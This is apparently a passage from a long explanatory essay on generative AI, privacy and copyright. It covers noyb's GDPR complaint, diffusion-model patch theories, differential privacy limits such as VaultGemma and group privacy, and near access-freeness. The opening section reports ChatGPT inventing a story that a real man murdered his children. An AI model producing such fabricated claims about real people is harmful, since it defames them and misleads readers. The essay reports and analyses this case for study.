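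It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the statement that announced the complaint, argues that a warning can't replace the legal duty. This is a fair point, since readers can't tell from a general warning which parts of an answer are false. But the GDPR requires only reasonable steps, and it judges accuracy in light of the purpose of the processing. No developer can check everything a model might say about millions of private people. A more realistic step would be to train the model to decline when it has little reliable information about someone.

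OpenAI's ability to correct mistakes is also in dispute. In April 2024, noyb filed an earlier complaint over a public figure's date of birth. noyb says OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. In Holmen's case, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that OpenAI pointed to its procedure for requesting corrections and deletions and was still reviewing the matter.

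In the complaint, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggests a fine. By then, ChatGPT had stopped telling the murder story because it now searches the web when users ask who someone is. noyb objects that the false information may remain inside the model, but it may never have been stored there as a claim. If the model made up the story from the usual pattern of crime reports, fine-tuning could suppress that version and leave the model able to make up another. Whether a model's weights can count as personal data is a separate dispute.

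Another of noyb's concerns, that the false story could enter a later model's training data, is easier to support. ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so that data could include Holmen's own exchange.

noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025, and argued that the authority could handle it because OpenAI's Irish office has no real control over the model. But by June 30, 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, according to noyb's case page. In late November 2026, the page still listed the complaint as pending, with no entries after June 30, 2025.

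## Images assembled from parts of many pictures

A formula with no neural network can predict most of what some small image generators will produce, by fitting together small patches from different training pictures. The evidence for something similar in language models is much weaker, and nobody has shown that one joins unrelated fragments into a protected text.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

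Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to every pixel of a picture, has a neural network estimate the clean picture, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this with many pictures and many amounts of noise. To generate a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates what clean picture might lie underneath, the software moves every pixel a small step toward that estimate, and the cycle repeats until no noise is left. If the user typed a request, the network also receives that text at every step.

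A very noisy image could have come from many different training pictures. The estimate with the smallest average error is therefore a blend of all of them, weighted by the probability that each is the one under the noise. As the noise falls, one picture gets nearly all the weight. Suppose there are only two training pictures, at squared distances of 4 and 6 from the current image. When the noise has a variance of 1, the closer picture gets 73 percent of the weight. When the variance is 0.1, it gets more than 99.99 percent at the same distances. Each denoising step also moves the image toward the closer picture, which raises that picture's weight further.

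A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would turn any noise into one of its training pictures. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude that anything original in a diffusion model's output comes from its failure to meet that objective, and they try to explain why the failures look like sensible new pictures.

### Fitting the data patch by patch

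Their explanation concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Two limits follow from this design. The estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighborhood around it, and the network treats a neighborhood the same way wherever it lies. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that a network can make under these limits. In words, and leaving out two factors that depend only on the amount of noise:

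pull on a pixel = the sum, over all training patches, of (color of the patch's central pixel − current color of the pixel) × (probability that this patch lies under the noise around the pixel)

A perfect model uses almost the same sum, but over whole pictures, so all its pixels share one set of probabilities, whereas here each pixel has its own. Because each pixel is computed from a small neighborhood, one corner of the image can converge to a patch from one training picture while the opposite corner converges to a patch from another. The network also treats all positions alike, so a patch can end up in a different place than in its training picture. A network that treated all positions alike but used the whole image could only produce training pictures shifted sideways or up and down.

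The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A perfect model could produce only those two pictures, but the formula produces patterns in which every pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide can appear, because each pixel's patch contains six pixels of its own color and three of the other. A lone white pixel on a black background can't, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black.

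*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that fill each position with one of K tokens instead of a continuous color. The paper explains why patches are much easier to learn than whole pictures by counting the possible versions of each. A 32-by-32 grid has K¹⁰²⁴ possible pictures, but a 3-by-3 patch has only K⁹ possible versions, so a training set that covers almost none of the pictures can still cover many of the patches.

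### How well the formula predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of tiny images: handwritten digits, clothes, celebrity faces, and CIFAR-10, which mixes animals and vehicles. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and the collection. They calibrated only the patch size, which starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels late in the process.

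The small late patches also explain why some of the networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of flaw. By the time a trouser leg takes shape, anything more than a few pixels away no longer affects it, so nothing keeps the number of legs at two. The formula also drew three-legged trousers when it started from the same noise.

For one of the networks trained on faces, the formula fitted better when each patch could only come from the same position in a training picture. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the training pictures, and this network can detect each pixel's position in the image.

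The match weakens for networks with attention layers, which let any part of an image influence any other. Kamb and Ganguli tested one such network on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect model. In the most common case, the network's picture resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a recognizable object where the mosaic was incoherent.

### Patches or pixel statistics?

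An r² of 0.77 is weak evidence that the larger network also assembles patches, because a Wiener filter, a much simpler method, does about as well. The filter estimates each clean pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the noisy ones. It uses only the average picture and the correlations between pixels, and never compares the image with any particular training patch.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared several methods against a stronger network, NCSN++. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

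| What predicts the network's picture | r² | Mean squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| Their own patch model, tuned on that second network | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Patch model by Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Patch formula by Kamb and Ganguli | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Perfect model | −0.14 | 17.90 |

The Wiener filter beats Kamb and Ganguli's formula on both measures. Better patch models clearly beat the filter in squared error but have little or no advantage in r², where the filter scored slightly higher than the tuned patch model on a collection of animal faces, 0.68 to 0.67. The patch models' pictures also lack global coherence. They are all far from matching a second trained network, so the theory is still missing something that real networks have in common. Most pictures in these collections show a single subject,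 and Niedoba and colleagues expect more complex pictures to be harder.

Researchers also disagree about why networks work locally. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training pictures rather than the convolutional design. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so even the best linear filter relies mostly on a pixel's neighbors. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the best linear filter uses distant pixels when the training pictures are aligned faces, and that invisibly small edits to the training pictures can change which pixels a network relies on.

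In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version has three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the area that each output pixel depends on. It produced fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied training pictures, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, although each pixel still depended on an area of the same size. Because the training data never changed, it can't alone explain the difference between copying and novelty. However, copying is much easier to provoke with so few training pictures.

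The same model can copy some training pictures and blend others. Studies from 2023 found image generators reproducing whole training pictures, and later work tried to predict which ones. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a rule based on how many similar pictures surround a given one. The expected number of these neighbors is the number of training pictures times the probability that a random picture falls close to the given one. If that number is far below one, the model will tend to copy the picture, and if it is large, the model will blend the neighbors into something new. The proof covers an idealized model of very high-dimensional data, but in experiments on CIFAR-10, small networks also copied isolated pictures most and kept copying them longest as the training set grew.

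### What changes in large, text-guided models

An image assembled from independently chosen patches could have a dog's head at one end and a cat's tail at the other. Large image generators rarely produce such mismatches, so distant parts of the picture must influence each other at some point.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, looked for that point in Meta's DiT-XL and in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-guided model from Stability AI. They restricted the attention layers so that each part of the image drew mainly on its surroundings, then measured how much the network's estimate changed. The estimate changed little for most of the process but a lot in a limited window, which in Stable Diffusion 3 came very near the start, when the image was still almost pure noise. Removing the text prompt or class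 label had its largest effect in about the same window.

A few months later, much the same team offered an explanation in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Stripes in one corner of a picture make stripes in another corner more likely, because both depend on whether the animal is a zebra. The team assumes that the subject accounts for some fixed share of such long-distance connections, and proves from this that local estimates can fail only while the subject of the picture is being settled. If they are right, telling the model the subject should reduce its need for distant context. In a test on 64 scenes in Stable Diffusion 3, a five-word description reduced the difference between local and global estimates by 20.7 percent, and descriptions of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4 percent. This supports the assumption, but most of the difference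 remained.

Once the subject of a picture is settled, large models may fill in fur, grass and brickwork much as the patch formula describes. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still makes coherent pictures when every self-attention layer covers only a 13-by-13 window. This doesn't show that the model builds each region from nearby content alone, because information can still cross the whole image through successive layers and steps, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their own restricted models. Nobody has used training patches to predict a large text-guided model's individual pictures nearly as accurately as Kamb and Ganguli did for small networks.

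### The Snoopy problem

The patch account describes where the pieces of an image come from, so it doesn't cover every kind of copying. A picture can copy a cartoon character without containing a piece of any earlier picture.

Suppose a training set contains thousands of drawings of Snoopy. He sleeps on his doghouse in one, dances in another and types in a third. Few pixels may match from one drawing to the next, so a search for near-duplicates would treat them as different pictures. But nearly all of them show a white dog with black ears and a round black nose, and many have his name in the caption. Each drawing reinforces the model's learning of those shared features, while the poses and backgrounds vary. The model can learn to draw Snoopy in a pose that no artist gave him, without memorizing any single drawing.

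The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely an image model is to copy it, which he calls the Snoopy problem. He found it hard to make the image generator Midjourney reproduce a particular painting by Salvador Dalí, but easy to make it draw Snoopy or Mickey Mouse. A model learns a character's consistent, distinctive traits from many examples, and those same traits make the character protectable. Sag extends the point to any simple image that recurs under a consistent label, such as Banksy's stencil of a girl with a balloon. Copying the stencil is closer to ordinary memorization, though, because most pictures of it show the same design.

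The Snoopy problem also complicates Merger and Goldt's distinction between copying and blending. By their rule, a model should blend the drawings of a popular character, since each drawing has many neighbors. The result would count as new in a memorization test because no training picture matches it closely, but to the character's owner it would still be a picture of Snoopy.

Altered copies of a text similarly strengthen a language model's memory of it. A good enough search can find those copies because they share long runs of words, but finding a character in pictures requires judging what each picture shows.

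### Tests with and without the character's name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image models and one video model on 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. Most of the analysis concerns Playground v2.5, an open image model. GPT-4V, a vision model, judged whether each picture showed the intended character.

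When the prompt was the character's name, about 60 percent of the 50 characters appeared. When it was a description of about 60 words, written by GPT-4 without the name, about 48 percent still appeared. The difference is only about six characters, and GPT-4V, which judged whether they appeared, was 82.5 percent accurate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much leaving out the name helps keep characters from appearing.

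The descriptions have the same weakness as the plot summaries in tests of book extraction. A careful description of Mario mentions the red cap, the mustache and the blue overalls, and an illustrator who had never seen him might draw him quite closely from it. A matched comparison using characters the model can't have seen would show how much of the 48 percent is recall.

Very short prompts are better evidence because the model must supply the missing details from training. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, although it doesn't include a cap, a mustache or a color. Luxi He and colleagues also ranked keywords by how often they occurred with a character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Prompts made of twenty top keywords produced more of the characters than full descriptions did. This suggests that captions link ordinary words to particular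 characters, so a user may get a famous character without asking for one. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but could still draw both from descriptive keywords.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current generators. Automated judges also vary a lot in quality. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), one detector found 90 percent of the pictures of Spider-Man, but only 40 percent of the pictures it flagged showed him. A study that relied on such a detector would greatly overstate how often models draw protected characters.

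### Are image generators collage tools?

In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over the use of their work to develop image generators (Center for Art Law, *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property*, 2024). The case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, became known for the claim that these generators are collage tools. By June 2023, the phrase was in a headline listed on Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*.

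The claim that generated images are assembled from parts of many pictures is surprisingly close to the truth for small convolutional networks. In Kamb and Ganguli's formula, every pixel of a finished picture has exactly the color of the central pixel of some training patch, and the patch around that pixel resembles that training patch more than any other. Trained networks produce similar pictures, but this doesn't show that they store patches and paste them in. The formula needs all the training pictures to make its comparisons, whereas a trained network has only its parameters.

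The pieces are also very small. A patch a few pixels wide might show part of an edge or a bit of blue sky. Thousands of pictures could contain nearly the same patch, so a match with one artist's work is little evidence that the patch came from that work.

Niedoba and colleagues cite research in which two models, trained on halves of a collection that had no pictures in common, produced nearly identical images from the same noise. If each image were a collage of particular works, the two models should have produced different images. The patch account can explain this result, because two large collections contain much the same small patches. If so, a patch comes from the whole collection more than from any one picture in it, which makes it harder still to trace an image to particular works.

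For large text-guided models, "collage" is mostly misleading. The overall composition depends on the prompt and on connections across the whole image, and a simple filter based on pixel correlations predicts the output of even some mid-sized networks about as well as patches do. The word can also understate the copying, because a model that reproduces an isolated training picture has copied one work rather than combined several. An artist who has drawn the same character in hundreds of comic strips could find that character in a model's output even if no patch of the output came from any strip.

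The court hasn't decided how the technology works. NYU JIPEL reports that in August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed but noted that they depended on whether the artists' works are contained in the systems in some form. He left that question for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that he has since moved the hearing from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027, at Andersen's request.

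## What differential privacy guarantees when information is spread over many records

A search for copies fails when an output matches no single source, whether it is a new drawing of Snoopy or a sentence rebuilt from three misquotations. Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the training data can change the probability of any result, so it avoids the need to compare outputs with sources. But this limit applies to single records. If many records contain the same secret, removing one of them changes little, and a model can reveal the secret without violating the guarantee.

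### Training with and without one record

Imagine that a developer trains a model twice, once on a dataset that includes a certain record and once on the same dataset without it. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in a single record. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any neighbors D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

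Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can raise or lower a probability by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance, δ. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4.

The limit depends on what a model would output without the record. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would output that Ilse Varga has kidney disease once in a million answers. Including the record can raise that to at most about 7 in a million. If the diagnosis were easy to guess and the model trained without the record gave it 10 percent of the time, the limit would be 74 percent.

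Recombined text can escape a copy detector, but this guarantee still covers it, because S can be any set of results, such as all models that quote the record, paraphrase it or combine it with another text. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this property, called post-processing, among the standard facts. An attacker who sends a million prompts and pieces the answers together has more chances of a lucky guess, but the same would be true with a model trained without the record.

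Developers usually achieve the guarantee with a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records to decide how to change the model. DP-SGD first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no record can have an unusually large effect. Then it adds random noise:

update = (sum of the shortened gradients + noise with standard deviation σ × C) / batch size

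Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, was trained with batches of about 518,000 text sequences and a σ of 0.61. One sequence can push the model by at most C in any direction, and the noise in each direction is typically around 0.6 C. Because each batch is selected at random, an observer also can't tell whether the sequence was in it. But if a thousand sequences in a batch push the model in the same direction, together they can push it by up to 1,000 C, while the noise stays the same. DP-SGD therefore hides what is peculiar to one record while still letting the model learn what many records share.

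### When several records share a secret

Suppose k records all contain the same secret. A developer could remove them one at a time, producing a chain of datasets in which each is a neighbor of the next. Every step can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k steps together can change it by e^ε multiplied by itself k times, or e^(kε). The δ terms build up too, because each step multiplies the earlier ones by e^ε and adds another. The result, known as group privacy, is

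Pr(with all k records) ≤ e^(kε) × Pr(with none of them) + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Take ε = 2, leave δ aside, and suppose that a model trained without any of the records would state the secret with probability one in a million:

| Records with the secret | Largest factor | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 16% |
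| 7 | 1,202,604 | None (the formula gives more than 100%) |

The δ term grows almost as fast. With VaultGemma's δ of about one in nine billion, the term is negligible for five records but exceeds 1 for thirteen. The formula then no longer limits the probability of any outcome, however improbable the secret was to begin with.

These figures are upper limits and don't predict what a model will do. With seven records, this formula no longer rules out a model stating a secret, but the model may still be unlikely to do so.

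The formula also overstates the worst-case privacy loss of DP-SGD, because it has to hold for every differentially private method. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact worst case for DP-SGD in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. For a fixed δ, they found that ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records, whereas it grows exponentially in the general formula. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. But even with the better calculation, the allowed probability multiplies as records accumulate, because ε is an exponent.

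In practice, models trained with differential privacy can have trouble learning even repeated facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) controlled how often facts appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only after it recurred several times, and with smaller ε the model failed to learn even facts that recurred much more often. This is reassuring about typical leakage, but it doesn't give developers a guarantee.

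### Separate clues and repeated copies

k can be smaller than the number of records that mention a secret. To connect Ilse Varga with her illness, a model needs both the newsletter that reveals her pseudonym, greyheron52, and the forum post about dialysis. Without the newsletter it could only guess, so the limit for a single record applies, and the probability that it makes the connection can rise from one in a million to at most 7 in a million. The same limit holds even if greyheron52 mentions dialysis in twenty posts, because removing just the newsletter would still leave the model guessing.

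If one of the three websites that misquote her sentence disappears, a model can still learn most of the sentence from the other two. The fair comparison is therefore with a dataset that lacks all three, which raises the limit to 403 in a million. The general formula gives no protection for the heavily repeated passages in SlimPajama, which have thousands of near-duplicates each.

Differential privacy is strongest against joining fragments that each appear in only one record, which is the kind of recombination with the least evidence. If a model joined a phrase from a novel to a phrase from a poem, and neither phrase appeared anywhere else, removing either work would prevent the combination, so the single-record limit would apply. The guarantee is much weaker when a model rebuilds a text from many near-copies, which experiments have repeatedly shown models doing.

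### VaultGemma and the 1,024-token record

The developer chooses what counts as a record, which is known as the unit of privacy. Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words.

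A sequence can hold several documents or only part of one, because Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones. It also sampled some documents more than once to give good sources more weight. Most sources contributed a document fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven, and the guarantee counts each repeat as a separate record. For a short document included twice, the general formula allows a factor of 55. For one included seven times, it allows a factor of 1.2 million, as in the last row of the table, even if the document appeared only once on the web.

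Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* that if information about a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. The first claim is a little stronger than the mathematics supports, since a sevenfold increase in probability matters if the fact was easy to guess. The second is what one would expect from group privacy.

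Tests of the finished model fit this account. The Google team ran the standard prefix-suffix test on about a million passages from the training data and found no exact matches and none within 10 percent in edit distance. A random sample contains mostly passages that occur rarely. The guarantee is strongest for these passages, and even ordinary models seldom reproduce them.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose passages that were more likely to cause trouble. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in The Pile, leaving out ones with obvious internal repetition:

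| Model | Exact completions | Within 10% in edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |

Private training seems to have reduced memorization of repeated text by about 30 percent, though no comparison in the table isolates its effect. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and Meta trained Llama on different data. Diwan and colleagues also had no unseen passages for comparison and couldn't check how often their passages occur in Google's data. Some of the 7.6 percent may be predictable text, but predictability can't explain how VaultGemma also completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a code that looks like random characters.

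This is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't cover text that many sequences share. It also shows that the finding of "no detectable memorization" was based on one sample of passages.

Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people, including a Mark Brown who works for Westminster City Council in London. The researchers rightly don't treat these matches as evidence of memorization. Someone with a name that common may well work for any large employer, and the details might come from many pages or match by chance.

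### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma performs about as well as models from 2019 or 2020. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 11 percent, compared with 40 percent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6 percent for the largest GPT-2. The gap was smaller on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where VaultGemma scored 52 percent and Gemma 3 scored 71 percent. The larger loss on trivia makes sense, because many trivia answers appear in relatively few documents, and DP-SGD doesn't distinguish obscure public facts from private ones.

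A model that hasn't learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, an automated checker found 37.7 percent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9 percent. These differences are small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant. The effect was clearer to human annotators, who found that among the better articles, the source supported 54 percent of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning but only 32 percent with ε = 16.

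The study didn't test statements about private people. If its results extend to such statements, training with differential privacy could make a model less likely to reveal a true fact about someone and more likely to invent a false one, as ChatGPT did about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

### Protecting everything one person wrote

Sinha and McKenna write that a larger unit of privacy would be better when the developer knows which user each text came from. With user-level differential privacy, neighboring datasets differ in everything one person contributed.

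This matters most for people who write a lot. Chua and colleagues used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Half the senders contributed at most two records, but one contributed 5,049. If differential privacy were applied to each email separately, the guarantee for that sender as a person would be practically worthless.

Researchers have tested two ways of protecting all of a person's records together. The simpler method keeps at most k records from each person and adds enough noise to hide the influence of any k records. The other draws a random set of people for each model update, averages each person's gradients, and shortens that average to length C if it is longer, so the same limit on influence applies to someone with 5,000 emails and someone with two.

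Both methods reduced accuracy. Chua and colleagues measured it as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. After fine-tuning on up to ten emails per sender, a small GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a collection of book summaries, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. The guarantee there treated all the text about one book as a unit, which is closer to what a developer would need to use differential privacy as copyright protection. However, the small increase may only mean that the model had little to learn from the summaries.

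Charles and colleagues worked on a larger scale, fine-tuning a model with 350 million parameters on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Drawing people instead of posts worked at least as well at every setting they tried, and every fine-tuned model did better than the original. The experiments were designed to compare methods, not to certify a product. The privacy calculation assumes that data is drawn at random, but the researchers shuffled it instead to save time, and they warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on that basis.

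So user-level training is feasible for fine-tuning when the authors are known, but text collected from the web usually has no reliable record of who wrote what.

### Alice's divorce

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that even a perfect list of authors wouldn't solve. In its main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting a divorce, and Bob replies with a question about custody of her children. Later, in a separate conversation, Bob tells Charlie about the divorce.

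Suppose a company trains a model on all these messages. If it removes the text in which Alice mentions her divorce, Bob's reply still reveals it to anyone who understands why people discuss custody. Removing everything Alice wrote would still leave Bob's messages, and removing her whole conversation with Bob would still leave his conversation with Charlie. User-level differential privacy guarantees that the model will behave much as if Alice had never used the service, but the model could still learn about her divorce from Bob's messages.

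A larger unit does help. Suppose, to extend the example, that Alice describes her divorce throughout a post of 5,000 tokens and publishes it on two websites, and that Bob mentions it in one message to Charlie. With ε = 2, the general formula gives these factors:

| Unit of privacy | Units that mention the divorce | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | At least 11 | At least 3.6 billion |
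| Document | 3 | 403 |
| User | 2 | 55 |

The comparison makes the larger units look slightly better than they are, since keeping ε at 2 takes more noise for whole users than for sequences. But it shows that user-level protection still has some value when only two people write about a secret.

The guarantee is very weak when hundreds of people share a secret. Brown and colleagues point to the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed in confidence for about a year before publication. At ε = 2, the bound for 300 people is a factor of e⁶⁰⁰, a number with 261 digits. Brown and colleagues argue that a fact can be private even when hundreds of people know it. A support group or a large company can keep a secret that everyone in it knows, so information doesn't stop being sensitive once a certain number of people know it.

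Ideally, they argue, the protected unit would be the secret itself, so that training with every mention of Alice's divorce would give nearly the same results as training with none. But someone would first have to find all the mentions, including Bob's question about custody. That would remove much of the appeal of differential privacy, which is that nobody has to decide which text is sensitive.

An earlier proposal, *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021), accepts that requirement and protects only the tokens that a separate program marks as sensitive, such as the digits in "My SSN is 123-45-6789". In a test on Wikipedia text with a small, now outdated kind of model, perplexity (lower is better) was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary DP-SGD and 160 when only digits were protected. Selective protection therefore harms the model's predictions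 less, but it doesn't help Alice, because a program that looks for digits or names would miss the question about custody. The guarantee also still covers only one record at a time.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that actual leakage is usually well below the formal limit, and that an individual is better off if a developer uses differential privacy than if not, but they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving". Their argument still applies because it depends on how people talk about each other, not on the models of 2022. They propose training only on text that its authors meant for the whole public. This has a similar problem, as they partly concede, because a page anyone can read may still be a leaked email or a post meant for friends.

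### When is an inference a violation?

Many researchers consider it a strength that differential privacy lets a model learn what many records share. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) explain why, using smoking as an example. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is higher than average. But the studies didn't violate his privacy, and scientists had established the link before he was born. Treating this kind of inference as a privacy violation would mean treating most of medical science as one too.

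Bun and colleagues were responding to a paper about the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau had adopted differential privacy. The paper found that voters' ethnicity could be predicted from their names and addresses about as well with the protected data as with the older data, and concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues reply that such a prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not a particular voter. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction can change even though her ethnicity hasn't.

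Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) make the opposing argument, in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, that hiding one person's record may not hide the person when other records carry traces of the same information. For example, suppose a contagious disease has infected either everyone or no one in a household of ten, and a health agency publishes the number of cases there with random noise that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5. Under this strict setting, one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.65. But the true count is either 0 or 10, and the standard noise for this ε has an average size of only 2. Anyone who guesses "infected" when the published number is above 5, and "healthy" otherwise, will be right about 96 percent of the time about every person in the house.

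No member of the household could have prevented this disclosure by withholding a record, which is all that differential privacy guarantees. That won't reassure the household, because the published number reveals something about these ten people that no study of the general population could.

Alice's divorce is more like the household case than the case of Mr. S. Researchers could delete Mr. S from every medical study and still reach the same conclusion about his risk, as long as they knew that he smoked. But if a developer deleted every message about Alice, the model would have no way to learn of her divorce. The definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because no single record makes much difference in either. An inference about Ilse Varga could be of either kind. If a model is told that she goes to the clinic on Thursdays, and has learned from many patients that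 Thursday is the day for dialysis, it is reasoning as a doctor would about Mr. S. If it has learned of her illness from a dozen neighbors who each mentioned it online, it is repeating what they said about her.

To cover the gossip, a guarantee would have to treat everything written about one person as a single record, whoever wrote it. The developer would need to recognize Varga in posts that call her greyheron52 or just "she". If the same rule applied to everyone, it would also keep a model from reliably learning who the prime minister is, because that is also a fact about one person that many people repeat.

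## Formal copyright guarantees and works that appear in pieces

Protecting copyright requires less of a model than protecting privacy does. Leaking one fact can harm Ilse Varga, but copyright doesn't cover facts, and copying a few words rarely infringes it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore proposed a weaker condition than differential privacy, which a developer can meet without adding noise to training. Like differential privacy, though, it protects a work that appears in one place in the training data much better than one that also appears in quotations, reviews and adaptations.

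### Near access-freeness

To prove copying in the United States, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues turn this into a comparison between two models. For each copyrighted work C, the developer names a "safe" model that trained without access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every set of outputs E,

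p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(E | x)

If E contains all outputs substantially similar to C, the formula limits how often the model can copy C. Raising k by one doubles the limit.

Whether a given k is small enough depends on the work. In the tests on whole books, Llama gave every 50-token passage in the unseen books a probability of about 10⁻²¹ or less. If a safe model gives a passage of Varga's memoir a probability of 10⁻²¹, a k of 20 limits the real model to about 10⁻¹⁵. But if the safe model would write a certain haiku once in a million attempts, the same k allows the real model to write it every time.

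A user can also paste a text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The safe model would repeat it too, so the condition still holds. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

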